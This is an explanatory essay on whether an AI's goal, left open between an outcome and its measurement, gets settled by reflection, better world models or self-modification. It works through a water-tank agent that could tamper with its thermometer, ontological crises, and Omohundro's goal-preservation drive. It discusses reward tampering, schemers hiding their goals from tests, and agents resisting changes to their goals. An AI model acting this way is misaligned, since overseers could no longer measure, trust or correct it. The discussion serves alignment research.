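# Whether reflection or self-modification settles an AI's indeterminate goal

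## What it means for a goal to be open between an outcome and its measurement

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by giving it a number, called a reward, after each action and adjusting the system so that actions that led to high numbers become more likely. The number nearly always comes from a measurement, such as a game score, a sensor reading or a human rater's verdict, but the people training the system care about what the measurement stands for. This raises the question of whether the trained agent aims at the measurement or at what it stands for, and whether the agent could settle this itself by reasoning about its values, learning more about the world or rewriting its own code. AI safety researchers care about the answer because an agent that aims at the measurement has a reason to interfere with the measuring instrument.

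Suppose an agent looks after a tank of water. Its designers want the water at 20 degrees, so they trained it by rewarding it whenever a thermometer in the tank read 20. The thermometer was always right during training. Now the agent can either heat the water or warm only the thermometer's probe and leave the water cold. Heating the water subtracts 3 from the agent's payoff, and warming the probe subtracts 1. Success adds 10, but what counts as success depends on the goal. An *outcome goal* concerns the state of the world that the designers wanted, here water at 20 degrees, while a *signal goal* concerns the measurement of that state used in training, here a reading of 20.

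| | Heat the water | Warm only the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome goal | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Signal goal | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

An agent with the outcome goal heats the water, while one with the signal goal warms the probe. Warming the probe is *tampering*, which means changing the signal, or whatever produces it, without bringing about the outcome. In *wireheading*, the extreme form of tampering, an agent takes direct control of its own reward signal. The water is the goal's *intended referent*, the thing in the world that the designers meant the goal to be about. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls signal goals "feedback-mechanism-related", and one of its examples is maximising the number that a human supervisor records.

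### Why training data cannot separate the two goals

In every training episode the reading was 20 exactly when the water was at 20, so any way of acting that earned full marks under one goal also earned full marks under the other. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does from what it observes, and a training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under every condition that occurs in training. The paper proves that if training doesn't favor any of the agents that perform optimally under those conditions over the others, it may produce one that competently pursues the wrong objective once conditions change.

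The proof depends on that indifference, which real training lacks. As Ngo and colleagues point out, the algorithm that adjusts a neural network also favours some solutions for reasons unrelated to the task, such as simplicity. A trained tank agent may therefore lean strongly towards either the outcome or its measurement, but neither the designers nor the agent can tell which from the training record alone.

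More data of the same sort does not separate the goals. Adding episodes in which the thermometer errs does separate them, but if the thermometer still determines the reward, those episodes reward the agent for following the reading, so the evidence favors the wrong goal. Friedl and colleagues prove a version of this for agents that answer questions. Suppose an agent learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. If the engineer's mistakes follow a pattern that the agent can learn, every agent that performs optimally in all cases ends up predicting the engineer's labels, errors included. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the goal stays open, and training may produce either an agent that predicts the labels or one that reports what it believes about the code.

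To push an agent toward the outcome, designers need an independent check. In another of the paper's examples, a weather-reporting agent learns that its wind gauge has jammed and always shows no wind. If the designers score its answers against observations from a different station, a capable agent disregards the gauge and infers the wind from its other measurements. This helps, but the second station now supplies the signal, so the same questions arise about it as about the thermometer.

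After training, the two goals can call for different actions, and behaviour then becomes informative. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and learned to do so by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe that its reward had turned negative. Such a failure might be plain incompetence. To check for this, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates "distinguishing" test levels, where the intended goal and a proxy conflict, from levels where they agree. The trained policies were capable where the goals agreed, and where they failed at the intended goal they still collected the proxy's return, although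 training had never used the proxy as a reward. The tank agent's choice between heater and probe is a distinguishing level in this sense.

### Underdetermined and indeterminate goals

Suppose the agent meets that choice and warms the probe. It may have had the signal goal all along, and the choice revealed it. In that case the goal was *underdetermined*, meaning that it was definite but the available evidence did not show which goal it was. Or perhaps, until the choice came up, no fact about the agent settled whether its goal concerned the water or the reading. Such a goal is *indeterminate*. An agent might discover an underdetermined goal by thinking hard about it, but if the goal is indeterminate, there is no fact yet to discover.

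The philosopher W. V. O. Quine drew this distinction for language, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains. Quine held that any body of evidence fits more than one scientific theory. This underdetermination is a limit on evidence and casts no doubt on whether there are facts about trees. He thought translation was worse off. Suppose a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. Both "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit-part" fit what the linguist observes, since whenever one is present the other is too. The linguist might point to the ear, then the foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the native words for "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", so the answer wouldn't settle which translation is right. Quine concluded that there is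 no fact about which is right for the linguist to discover.

Noam Chomsky objected that Quine's indeterminacy is only ordinary underdetermination. Nobody infers from rival theories of physics that there are no facts about tables, he argued, so we shouldn't infer from rival translations that there are no facts about meaning. Quine replied that translation varies even after we have adopted a complete theory of nature, which fixes all the facts about tables. He also held that if the physical facts don't determine the answer to a question, it has no answer. Both steps can be disputed. Simon Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock, for instance, find it unacceptable to deny speakers authority over what their own words mean. Still, one can reject Quine's thesis about language and keep the distinction between underdetermination and indeterminacy, because it only requires that *some* questions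 about content could lack an answer.

The tank also differs from the rabbit because the water's temperature and the probe's reading can diverge, whereas rabbits and undetached rabbit-parts are always found together. This helps because the agent may be disposed to pursue one over the other when they diverge. Quine counted dispositions among the facts, so what the agent would do if someone offered it the probe matters even if nobody ever does. An agent with a steady disposition to warm the probe therefore has a definite goal between these two, even if its designers don't know it. The goal is really indeterminate only if the agent's dispositions, internal workings and history all fail to favour one interpretation.

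Ngo and colleagues describe a planning agent, PlaNet, that learns one model of how its situation changes and another of how much reward each situation brings. A tank agent built this way could get into that state if it had no need in training to represent the water's temperature and the thermometer's reading separately. It could learn a single internal quantity, T, that rose and fell with both, and a reward model that predicts high reward for T = 20. There may then be no answer to whether T represents the temperature or the reading.

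Dennett makes much the same point about a thermostat in *True Believers* (1981). Its control mechanism could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to other devices, so its inner states hardly deserve to count as beliefs about heat. If the thermostat also had eyes to see people shivering, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to shop for boiler fuel, fewer interpretations would fit it equally well. As Dennett enriches it in this way, eventually only one interpretation remains in practice, though never in principle. He adds that in degenerate cases there is no fact of the matter about exactly what a creature believes and desires, and that when and why this happens is an objective question.

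On this view, indeterminacy should become rarer as agents become more capable. That seems right for wild alternatives such as train speed, but it is less clear for an outcome and its measurement. Cameras and a grasp of physics would give the tank agent two concepts where it had one, but they wouldn't settle which of the two the old reward model attaches to.

### Flies, dark spots and training histories

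Perhaps a system's history can settle what its goal is when its present structure does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes how philosophers of mind have tested this idea on the frog, which snaps at flies and at almost anything else small, dark and moving. According to teleological theories, what a mental state represents depends on what evolution selected the relevant mechanism for. Jerry Fodor objected that if flies and small, dark, moving things coincided in the frog's habitat, snapping at one was exactly as adaptive as snapping at the other, so selection cannot settle which of them the frog's visual state represents. This affects what counts as a mistake, because a frog that snaps at a small, dark, moving thing other than a fly has misrepresented it if the state means "fly", but not if it means "small, dark and moving". Likewise,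 warming the probe is a mistake under the outcome goal and a success under the signal goal.

The usual answer to Fodor is that selection is causal. Evolution selected hearts for pumping blood and not for thumping, although the two go together, because only the pumping helped animals survive. As Karen Neander and others noticed, this answer works well for hearts but less well for the frog, because frogs got fed by detecting small dark moving things, so both properties played a causal role. The same is true of the tank agent. Hot water warmed the probe, the probe changed the reading, and the reading triggered the reward, so both the water and the reading helped cause the reward.

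Theorists disagree about which link in the chain the frog's state represents. If content depends on what the visual system can respond to, the state represents the moving spot, since frogs' eyes are not sensitive to nutrients. Ruth Millikan ties content to the conditions under which using the state benefits the frog, which suggests that it represents food. Nicholas Agar combines the two and says the state represents small, dark, moving food. David Papineau and Daniel Dennett accept that the content is indeterminate in such a simple animal.

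Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, applies this style of argument to machines, claiming that a system trained by reinforcement learning has goals because of how it learned, somewhat as a heart has a function because of how it evolved. The learning process must respond to the later consequences of actions, so an image classifier that only learns the right label for each picture has no goals in this sense. If that is right, the tank agent has a goal, but it raises the same problem as the frog's. A theory that bases the goal on what the reward mechanism could respond to would favour the reading, while one that bases it on what made the arrangement useful to the people who built it would favour the water. Butlin's definition of agency, which refers to a process that functions to promote a specific form of feedback, seems to favour the reading, but a defender of the outcome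 goal could fairly reply that heating was the only thing the agent ever learned to do.

This disagreement may show that the goal is indeterminate, or only that the theories are unfinished. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* counts a theory as having an indeterminacy problem if it allows several contents where science and common sense allow just one. We are confident that there is one correct content for people, and arguably for frogs, so a theory that returns several has failed. Nobody has that confidence about a newly trained agent, so in that case several contents might be the correct answer. There is also no agreed way to measure an AI system's goals. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats the precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" that such a measurement could use as work still to be done.

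### Why an indeterminate goal is not a mixture

An agent might also care about both the water and the reading. Ngo and colleagues allow for policies that learn several goals in training, some intended and some not. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris describe "kludges", collections of motives that together earn the maximum reward. They argue that a kludge can fit training just as well as a pure reward-seeker or a schemer can. A schemer is an agent that performs well in training because it wants influence later for some end of its own. An agent with any of these motivations, including a kludge, has a definite goal.

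In the tank example, the agent puts weight *w* on the outcome and 1 − *w* on the signal. Heating the water achieves both, so it scores 7 whatever *w* is. Warming the probe achieves only the signal, so it scores 10(1 − *w*) − 1 = 9 − 10*w*. The agent tampers when this is more than 7, which happens when *w* is below 0.2. An agent that weights the outcome and the signal equally scores warming the probe at 4, so it heats the water.

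In general, the threshold is the cost of heating minus the cost of tampering, divided by 10. If heating cost 7 instead of 3, the threshold would rise to 0.6 and the evenly divided agent would tamper too. Experimenters can therefore measure *w* by raising the cost of heating step by step and noting when the agent switches to tampering. An agent with *w* at 0.5 switches once heating costs more than 6.

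An agent with an indeterminate goal has a set of *completions*, which are fully definite goals that each agree with everything now true of the agent, so there is no *w* to measure. The outcome goal is one completion and the signal goal is another. There may be many more, since signals have parts. Mallen and Shlegeris distinguish the reward that the training algorithm uses from the copy of it in a log file, and an agent could aim at either. Where the completions agree, the agent's preferences can be definite. Heating scores 7 under both the outcome goal and the signal goal, and doing nothing scores 0 under both, so the agent heats rather than sit idle. The two goals disagree about whether heating is better than warming the probe, so the agent's indeterminate goal does not rank those options.

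The agent will still act, and what it does may depend on habits unrelated to temperature. A cautious agent that compares worst cases would heat the water (7 against −1), while one that compares best cases would warm the probe (9 against 7). Neither rule reveals a goal the agent already had, but the rule it happens to use could determine whether the water gets heated.

An agent that is uncertain which definite goal it has differs from both a mixed agent and an agent whose goal is indeterminate, though its expected values are calculated in the same way as the mixed agent's. If it gives probability *p* to having the outcome goal, it expects 9 − 10*p* from the probe, just as a mixed agent would with *p* in place of *w*. At *p* = 0.5, the uncertain agent heats the water and expects 7. If it could learn its goal first, it would end up with 7 or 9 at even odds, 8 on average, so it would give up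 as much as 1 to learn its goal. The evenly mixed agent would give up nothing, because it already knows what it wants. An agent whose goal is indeterminate might well give something up, in the mistaken belief that it has a definite goal to learn.

### Three processes and four possible results

Everything so far concerns the agent as training leaves it, but the agent may change afterward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a 2026 follow-up to Mallen and Shlegeris's post, acknowledges that predictions from training leave out the effects of reflection and deliberation, which might be the main cause of AI motivations. Three processes are at issue, and they are easy to confuse.

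*Reflection* is an agent's reasoning about what its own goals are or should be. The tank agent might ask, for example, why anyone would put a thermometer in a tank. Reflection directly affects the agent's beliefs about itself, and affects its conduct only through those beliefs.

*Self-modification* is an agent's deliberate change to its own goals, code, instructions or future learning. The tank agent could write "the water, whatever the thermometer shows" into its standing instructions, or arrange for further training with a second thermometer. It could do either without reflecting first.

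An agent's *world model*, its representation of what exists and how those things behave, becomes richer through ordinary learning. The agent learns that heat passes from the water to the probe and that one can warm the probe alone, so it replaces its single quantity T with two. It can do this without thinking about its goals, though it may then face the problem of what to do with a goal stated in the old terms, which the literature calls an ontological crisis. Better knowledge does not necessarily bring better aims. Ngo and colleagues observe that when an agent's model of reward is biased, improving its world model can make matters worse, because it then plans more competently toward the wrong thing.

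Each process could have any of four results. The agent may *discover* a goal that was already definite, as when it was always going to heat the water and now knows this. It may *make an open goal definite* by settling on one completion. It may *replace* a definite goal with another, as when an agent that would reliably have warmed the probe persuades itself to care about the water instead. Or it may *leave the goal open*, because it never notices the question or sees no reason to answer it.

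An agent whose goal is open between an outcome and its measurement might leave it open on reflection. Agents with definite goals usually have an instrumental reason to preserve them, but that reason presupposes a goal to preserve, so it doesn't show that a reflective agent would settle an open one. Rewriting the goal to be about the water would serve the outcome goal, and rewriting it to be about the reading would serve the signal goal. An agent torn between these completions might make neither change. Its openness would then be *reflectively stable*, meaning that the agent would keep it even if it could choose to change it.

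### What evidence would tell the results apart

Asking the agent afterwards is not enough to tell whether it discovered its goal or decided on it. We would expect it to say "I wanted warm water all along" after a discovery, but also after a decision it mistook for a discovery. Those who side with Blackburn and Searle on first-person authority might trust such a report from a person, but whether a trained network has that kind of authority over its own goals is a large part of what is in question.

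Artificial agents permit a better experiment because they can be copied. Researchers could save copies of the tank agent before it reflects, then offer some of them the heater and the probe at a range of prices, varying details that should not matter, such as the order of the options or the wording of the task. Other copies would reflect first and then receive the same offers.

| Result of reflection | Choices without reflection | Choices after reflection |
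|---|---|---|
| Discovers a definite goal | Steady | Steady, with the same switching price |
| Makes an open goal definite | Shift with irrelevant details | Steady |
| Replaces the goal | Steady | Steady, with a different switching price |
| Leaves the goal open | Shift with irrelevant details | Still shift |

The same comparison works for self-modification or a course of physics lessons, but it has weaknesses. An agent that never pictured the probe apart from the water has to learn the difference before it can choose, and the lesson may partly settle the goal. Shifting choices are also ambiguous, because a definite goal can vary with context. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model that cares about exploiting flaws in its reward when it writes code and behaves well in conversation. An experimenter who mixed the two contexts could mistake its goal for an open one. The goal is better thought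 of as definite if a short description of the contexts predicts the choices, but indeterminacy starts to look like the better account if nothing shorter than a list of every case will do. Some agents presumably fall in between, and for them the question has no sharp answer.

Deception is a more serious worry. Shah and colleagues point out that an agent with an undesired goal will behave in training just like the agent its designers intended if it can foresee being penalized for showing that goal. Steady choices in a test might then show only what the agent wants its testers to believe. Mallen and Shlegeris discuss a partial remedy, the "honest test", in which developers credibly offer high reward for some harmful or useless act. A reward-seeker takes the offer, even knowing that the developers will then try to train the tendency away, while an agent that wants lasting influence refuses it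 so as to keep its goal hidden. For the tank, developers would promise full reward for a reading of 20, however the agent obtains it. If the agent then warms the probe, that is fairly good evidence of a signal goal. An agent that declines may care about the water, or it may be protecting a goal unrelated to the tank.

We can also learn which way an open goal tends to settle, and why, by having many copies of the agent reflect from different prompts, with different examples available. If nearly all of them settle on the water, something in the agent, or in reflection itself, favours the intended referent. If they settle on whatever the opening prompt happened to mention, the prompt determined the goal.

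## An agent whose model of the world is replaced

Learning better physics can leave an agent unable to apply its goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) describes a hypothetical agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent models the world as moving atoms and calculates temperature from their motion. Then it learns quantum mechanics, and its new model may not include atoms. The agent now predicts the world better, but it can't tell which of the predicted states are the ones it wanted.

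De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, an ontology being the set of things and states that a model includes. *Ontological Crisis*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, also applies the term to people. Its example is a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild the preferences that depended on it. An artificial agent's utility function assigns a number to each state in the agent's model. If the agent replaces that model, the function assigns no number to the new states, not even zero, so the agent cannot rank its plans until something supplies the missing values.

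A goal defined over sensor readings still applies when an agent's model of the world is replaced, because the sensors deliver the same kinds of readings whatever the agent comes to believe about atoms. De Blanc's example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which always tries to maximise the values in its reward channel. He finds this solution unsatisfactory because builders care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may seek to manipulate. Still, a goal about outcomes survives the change only if something translates it into the new model, which is some reason to expect agents that learn a lot to drift towards goals about sensor readings.

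### How de Blanc translates a goal

De Blanc works with models that have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes one of a fixed set of actions, and the world moves to a state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state. The agent then gets a reading with a probability that depends on the state the world has reached. A model therefore consists of a table of transition probabilities for each action and one table of reading probabilities. Let M₀ˣ be the old model's transition table for action *x* and R₀ its reading table, and let M₁ˣ and R₁ be the corresponding tables for the new model.

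To apply its old utility function to the new model, the agent needs a function φ that maps each new state to an old state, or to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is the expected utility of the old states φ maps it to. If φ assigns probability 0.3 to an old state with utility 1 and probability 0.7 to one with utility 0, the new state has utility 0.3.

De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, whatever labels their states carry. If the models have the same structure, φ should match them up exactly, and if they have nearly the same structure it should nearly do so. He finds such a φ as follows:

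1. Add a second function, φ⁻¹, that takes old states to new ones. Despite the name, it need not be a true inverse.
2. Take a new state, translate it into the old model with φ, let the old model predict the effect of an action, and translate the prediction back with φ⁻¹. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly.
3. Do the same in the other direction, using the new model to simulate the old one.
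4. Check that the two models also predict similar readings once φ or φ⁻¹ has translated the states.
5. Adjust φ and φ⁻¹ until the total mismatch is as small as possible.

He measures mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q). It is zero when the distribution q agrees with the true distribution p, and it grows as q gives less probability to things that happen under p. If q rules out something that p allows, it is infinite. Summing it over the columns of each table, the agent minimises

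Σₓ KL(M₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹M₀ˣφ) + KL(R₁ ‖ R₀φ) + Σₓ KL(M₀ˣ ‖ φM₁ˣφ⁻¹) + KL(R₀ ‖ R₁φ⁻¹).

The two terms for readings follow de Blanc's description in words rather than his printed formula, which also applies the translation between states to the readings, though readings aren't states.

He tries the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four locations, and it can move left or right. It sees whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that there are five locations. Intuitively it should still go to the right end, though de Blanc allows that, at a stretch, it might stop one step short, since the corridor is longer than expected. A simple search from random starting values found several local optima. The best result from ten runs was this:

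| New location | Old location assigned by φ | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about ½ each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

Translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original state, and the agent still wants to stand at the right end. But this case is easy because the new right end looks and behaves like the old one. In both models, an agent at the right end that tries to go further right stays where it is.

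### The warmed probe

Looks and behaviour come apart in the tank. De Blanc does not discuss thermometers, so the following is only an illustration of his method.

Suppose the agent's old model has two states, warm water, worth 1, and cold water, worth 0. The thermometer always reads 20 in warm water and 12 in cold water. With the heater off, warm water turns cold with probability 0.5 at each step and cold water stays cold. With the heater on, cold water turns warm with probability 0.5 at each step and warm water stays warm. The agent then learns of a third state, in which the water is cold but a lamp keeps the probe warm, so the thermometer reads 20.

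| | Heater off | Heater on | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| New state: cold water, warmed probe | Water stays cold | Water turns warm with probability 0.5 | 20 |
| Old "cold" | Stays cold | Turns warm with probability 0.5 | 12 |
| Old "warm" | Turns cold with probability 0.5 | Stays warm | 20 |

The new state behaves like the old "cold" state but has readings like those of the old "warm" state. If the agent matches states by their dynamics, it assigns the new state to "cold", gives it a utility of 0 and has the outcome goal. If it matches them by their readings, it assigns the new state to "warm", gives it a utility of 1 and has the signal goal.

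De Blanc's criterion uses dynamics and readings together, so we have to work out which prevails. We match the ordinary warm and cold states to their namesakes and choose the best φ⁻¹ for each way of assigning the new state. The transition terms alone then give 2.39 for "cold" and 2.72 for "warm" (in natural logarithms; lower is better). The score for "cold" is above zero because the old model has only one cold state, so φ⁻¹ can't determine whether the probe is warm. The dynamics therefore narrowly favour the outcome goal.

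Including the readings reverses this. If the new state counts as "cold", the mismatch is infinite, because the old model predicts a reading of 12 with certainty and the thermometer reads 20. If it counts as "warm", the total stays at 2.72. De Blanc's method also allows the state to be split between the two, but an even split scores worse, at about 4. In this example, then, his procedure gives the agent the signal goal.

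A less reliable thermometer hardly helps. If the old model allowed cold water to read 20 one time in a hundred, the penalty for "cold" would fall from infinity to ln 100, or about 4.6, which is still far larger than the 0.33 by which the dynamics favour it. The sum also contains transition terms for every action but only one pair of terms for readings, so the weight of the dynamics relative to the readings depends on how many motors the agent has, though that number seems irrelevant.

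The dynamics don't always determine the outcome either. Suppose the probe cooled just as the water does, instead of staying warm under a lamp. It would lose its heat with probability 0.5 per step when the heater was off and keep it when the heater was on. The new state would then behave consistently with either old state, and the choice between them would have to rest on the readings alone.

De Blanc presents his method as ad hoc and hopes to open the subject. When jimrandomh (2011) invited discussion of the paper in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reply called the search for specific algorithms doomed or at least highly premature, because choosing an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems. Another asked why de Blanc had used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The choice matters in the tank example, because the infinite penalty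 comes from this measure, and the dynamics might have outweighed the penalty if the measure had an upper limit.

The philosophical complaint also seems right. If φ may depend only on the structure of the two models, the agent cannot take into account what its designers meant by "warm". The procedure finds the intended referent when the models' structure happens to lead to it, as it does in the corridor.

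### Agents that never abandon their first model

In another early forum discussion, a commenter objected that the kind of agent people usually imagine would never have an ontological crisis. If designers state an agent's prior (its initial probabilities for every hypothesis) and its utility function in the same terms, the agent cannot give up those terms. It either becomes more and more confused or uses the old terms to model its new observations. Its utility function still applies, though perhaps no longer to what the designers had in mind.

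*Ontology identification*, an essay on LessWrong, describes AIXI-atomic, a hypothetical agent with unlimited computing power that wants to maximise the amount of diamond, which it defines as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. It can only consider hypotheses in which the universe is made of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest remaining hypothesis is that an enormous computer in such a universe simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's webcam shows. The agent never has to translate its goal, but it now tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe outside that computer and no longer cares about real diamond.

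The objection applies to agents whose hypotheses and utility function are all expressed in one language, fixed in advance. It doesn't apply to the tank agent, which can replace its single quantity T with two. For agents it does apply to, the question about the warmed probe still comes up, but earlier. If the original language can't express the difference between water and probe, the agent misdescribes what it finds. If it can, the utility function already assigned a value to a warmed probe in cold water before the agent encountered one, whether or not the designers considered that case.

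### Rescuing a utility function

In *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on Arbital, a site that explained AI alignment concepts, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that when X turns out to consist of Y, an agent should by default feel about Y as it felt about X. His example is people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn from physicists that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Yudkowsky thinks they should say that the moving particles *are* the heat and go on valuing it, rather than conclude that heat doesn't exist and that nothing they valued does either.

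The article presents this as a principle about what an agent should do. It compares a confused agent with two possible successors, one that has erased its concern for warmth and one that values the motion of particles. Neither successor wants to become the other, so the confused agent cannot choose between them by seeking consistency. Yudkowsky argues for the rescue by appealing to the agent's present, unorganised intuitions, by which it would not seem sensible to end up valuing nothing. AIXI-atomic is close to an example of an agent that has not been rescued in this way.

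The rule works well for heat because the motion of particles is all of what people called heat. But in the tank case, the agent's T had followed both the water's temperature and the reading, which can now differ, and it did not turn out to consist of either. Arbital considers a similar case, in which people had lumped together the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one valuable "warmth". They might decide to value both, or the discovery might change how they feel about one of them. The article calls this a complex rescue and says it may not be obvious which of the new things should be given the old value.

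Yudkowsky's example also assumes a distinction between outcome and signal. His imaginary people want the outside world to be warm and would not be satisfied with deceiving themselves that it is, so the rescue gives them a goal about particles in the world. The tank agent's difficulty is that nothing specifies whether it wants the outcome or the signal.

Under another test in the article, a good rescue should resemble what the agent would have come to value if it had always known the true state of affairs. A tank agent that understood probes from the start of training would have represented the water and the reading separately, but its training would still have fitted both goals. The test also replaces the question of what the actual agent wants with what a better-informed agent would have learned, which depends on the details of that agent's training.

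### Extrapolating a concept

Stuart Armstrong, who has written about ontological crises since 2011, came to see them as one case of a more common phenomenon. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, calls it *model splintering*. Features that used to occur together stop doing so, and a concept that relied on the connection no longer applies cleanly. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because everything else about death followed. A police AI with that definition would now arrest heart transplant surgeons. As medicine advanced, people adopted a definition based on the brain, and they may have to revise it again if doctors learn to repair brains.

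When the concept is part of a goal or reward, the primer calls the problem *value splintering*. One of its examples is an AI that is supposed to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide, as measured by a network of sensors, and finds that it can interfere with the sensors. This is a larger version of the tank example. The remedy is *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept to the new circumstances while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

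Without such a step, the system tends to default to whatever was easiest to learn. Franklin and colleagues cite a classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays until researchers found that it was detecting chest drains, which treat the condition. They also cite agents that learned to play CoinRun, a platform game that rewards reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When testers moved the coin, the agents tended to ignore it and run to the right.

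Armstrong has suggested a way for an agent to notice the problem. The agent looks for every reasonably simple reward function over its new features that gives the old rewards in all the old situations. If these functions also agree about the new situations, nothing has splintered. If they disagree, the agent has found an ambiguity, and it can ask its designers or act cautiously. The tank agent would find that "water at 20" and "reading of 20" both reproduce its training rewards but disagree about the warmed probe. If it then judged actions by their worst-case reward, it would heat the water, and if the heater broke it would do nothing. It is the caution that pushes the agent towards the intended outcome.

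The order in which the agent learns things can also matter. Suppose it can perceive only the reading when it moves from training into a world where people warm probes. It can then extend its goal only as a goal about readings. When it later gets a camera and can tell the water from the probe, it finds no ambiguity, because the goal it is now extending is about readings. Had it received the camera first, both candidate goals would have been open. Armstrong advises checking a new model directly against the training situations instead of against the agent's latest version of its goal. The tank agent would then find the ambiguity it had missed.

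### Whether there is a fact about the right mapping

Neither Yudkowsky nor Armstrong claims to have found a fact that settles every case. Yudkowsky's rescue resolves what he describes as a degree of freedom in the agent's earlier, confused state. Armstrong holds that the concept of happiness will splinter as the world grows stranger, and that people will then choose which parts to keep calling happiness. He also thinks some answers are clearly better than others, and that statues of happy people shouldn't count. Human judgement about the concept therefore limits the choice, but a tank agent may have nothing that corresponds to that judgement.

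Translating even a precise concept can involve a choice about values. *Ontology identification* asks whether the diamond-maximiser, once it knows about neutrons, should count carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. The physics is settled, but it doesn't determine what the agent should care about. The essay also considers identifying diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds. For the tank, this would mean valuing whatever causes readings of 20, which in training was warm water. But the warm probe was also a cause of those readings, and a nearer one, so the agent would have to decide which cause counts, as do the theorists who disagree about what the frog's visual state represents.

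A mathematical result comes closer to supplying a fact. *Natural Latents* (2025) considers two agents that have learned different models of the same environment, and gives conditions under which one agent's internal concepts are guaranteed to be functions of the other's. The theorems also cover cases that meet the conditions only approximately. Where they hold, the agent does not get to choose whether an old concept has a counterpart in the new model. This would help with atoms and quantum fields. It is less clear that it helps with T, which has two good counterparts in the new model for as long as the thermometer works. The theorems address which concepts can be translated, but the tank agent also needs to know which of the two counterparts its goal is about.

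An agent still has a decision-theoretic reason to want the finer distinctions. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) models an agent that has a single value for a coarse act and is unsure how that value divides among the act's components. For the tank agent, "get T to 20" divides into heating the water and warming the probe. Suppose the components would turn out to be worth u₁ and u₂, and the coarse act yields them with probabilities *q* and 1 − *q*. Before refining its values, the agent can only choose the coarse act, with expected value qu₁ + (1 − q)u₂. Afterwards it can pick the better component, and the paper proves that the expected gain is strictly positive. But the proof starts from probabilities over the values of u₁ and u₂. If the goal is indeterminate, those values depend on which rule the agent uses to divide the old value, and the theorem doesn't specify that rule.

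### What the better model does by itself

Suppose the tank agent acquires a perfect model of the tank and nothing else changes. It now knows that the water and the reading can differ, and how each of its actions would affect both. If it already had a definite goal, it can now pursue that goal more efficiently. An agent with the signal goal discovers the probe and may begin tampering with it, even though what it wants has not changed. If the tank agent's goal was indeterminate, it now sees two completions of what it had taken to be one goal, and it needs a further rule to choose between them.

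In a trained network, nobody has to write such a rule. The part that predicts reward keeps responding to whatever input it gets from the improved model. If that part computes T mainly from the latest reading, it will count a warmed probe as success. If it also uses the agent's memory that the heater has been off for an hour, it may not. Whether the agent pursues the outcome or the signal would then depend on a detail of how the network estimates temperature, which neither the agent nor its designers ever regarded as a decision about values.

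## An agent that can rewrite its own utility function

An agent that can edit its own code could settle an indeterminate goal by replacing it with a definite one. But most of the theory about such agents explains why they would leave their goals alone. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification and their utility-measurement systems from corruption.

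A change of goal affects everything an agent does afterwards, and the agent judges those later actions by its current goal when it considers the change. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript of a talk on the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books and could acquire the goal of burning them. It would then spend its future working against what it currently wants, so it has a strong reason to refuse.

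Omohundro also expected these systems to make their goals explicit. Builders may leave a goal implicit in a complicated algorithm, and later modifications are unlikely to preserve it, so a careful system will write its goal down before it starts modifying itself. If the goal is definite but buried, writing it down is a kind of discovery. But the tank agent's single quantity T never distinguished the water from the reading, so any explicit version of its goal has to add something. A forum post, *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, discusses Omohundro's claim alongside Yudkowsky's prediction that an AI will at first improve itself haphazardly, perhaps with some drift in its values, and that its values will freeze once it is smart enough to guarantee its improvements. If that is right, an agent with an open goal may be left with whatever version it happened to write down before the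 freeze.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned Omohundro's argument into theorems and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model, the agent acts at each step and receives a percept, which is whatever the environment sends back. A utility function gives each history of actions and percepts a number between 0 and 1. The agent adds up these numbers over time, multiplying each one by a discount factor γ (less than 1) for every step of delay.

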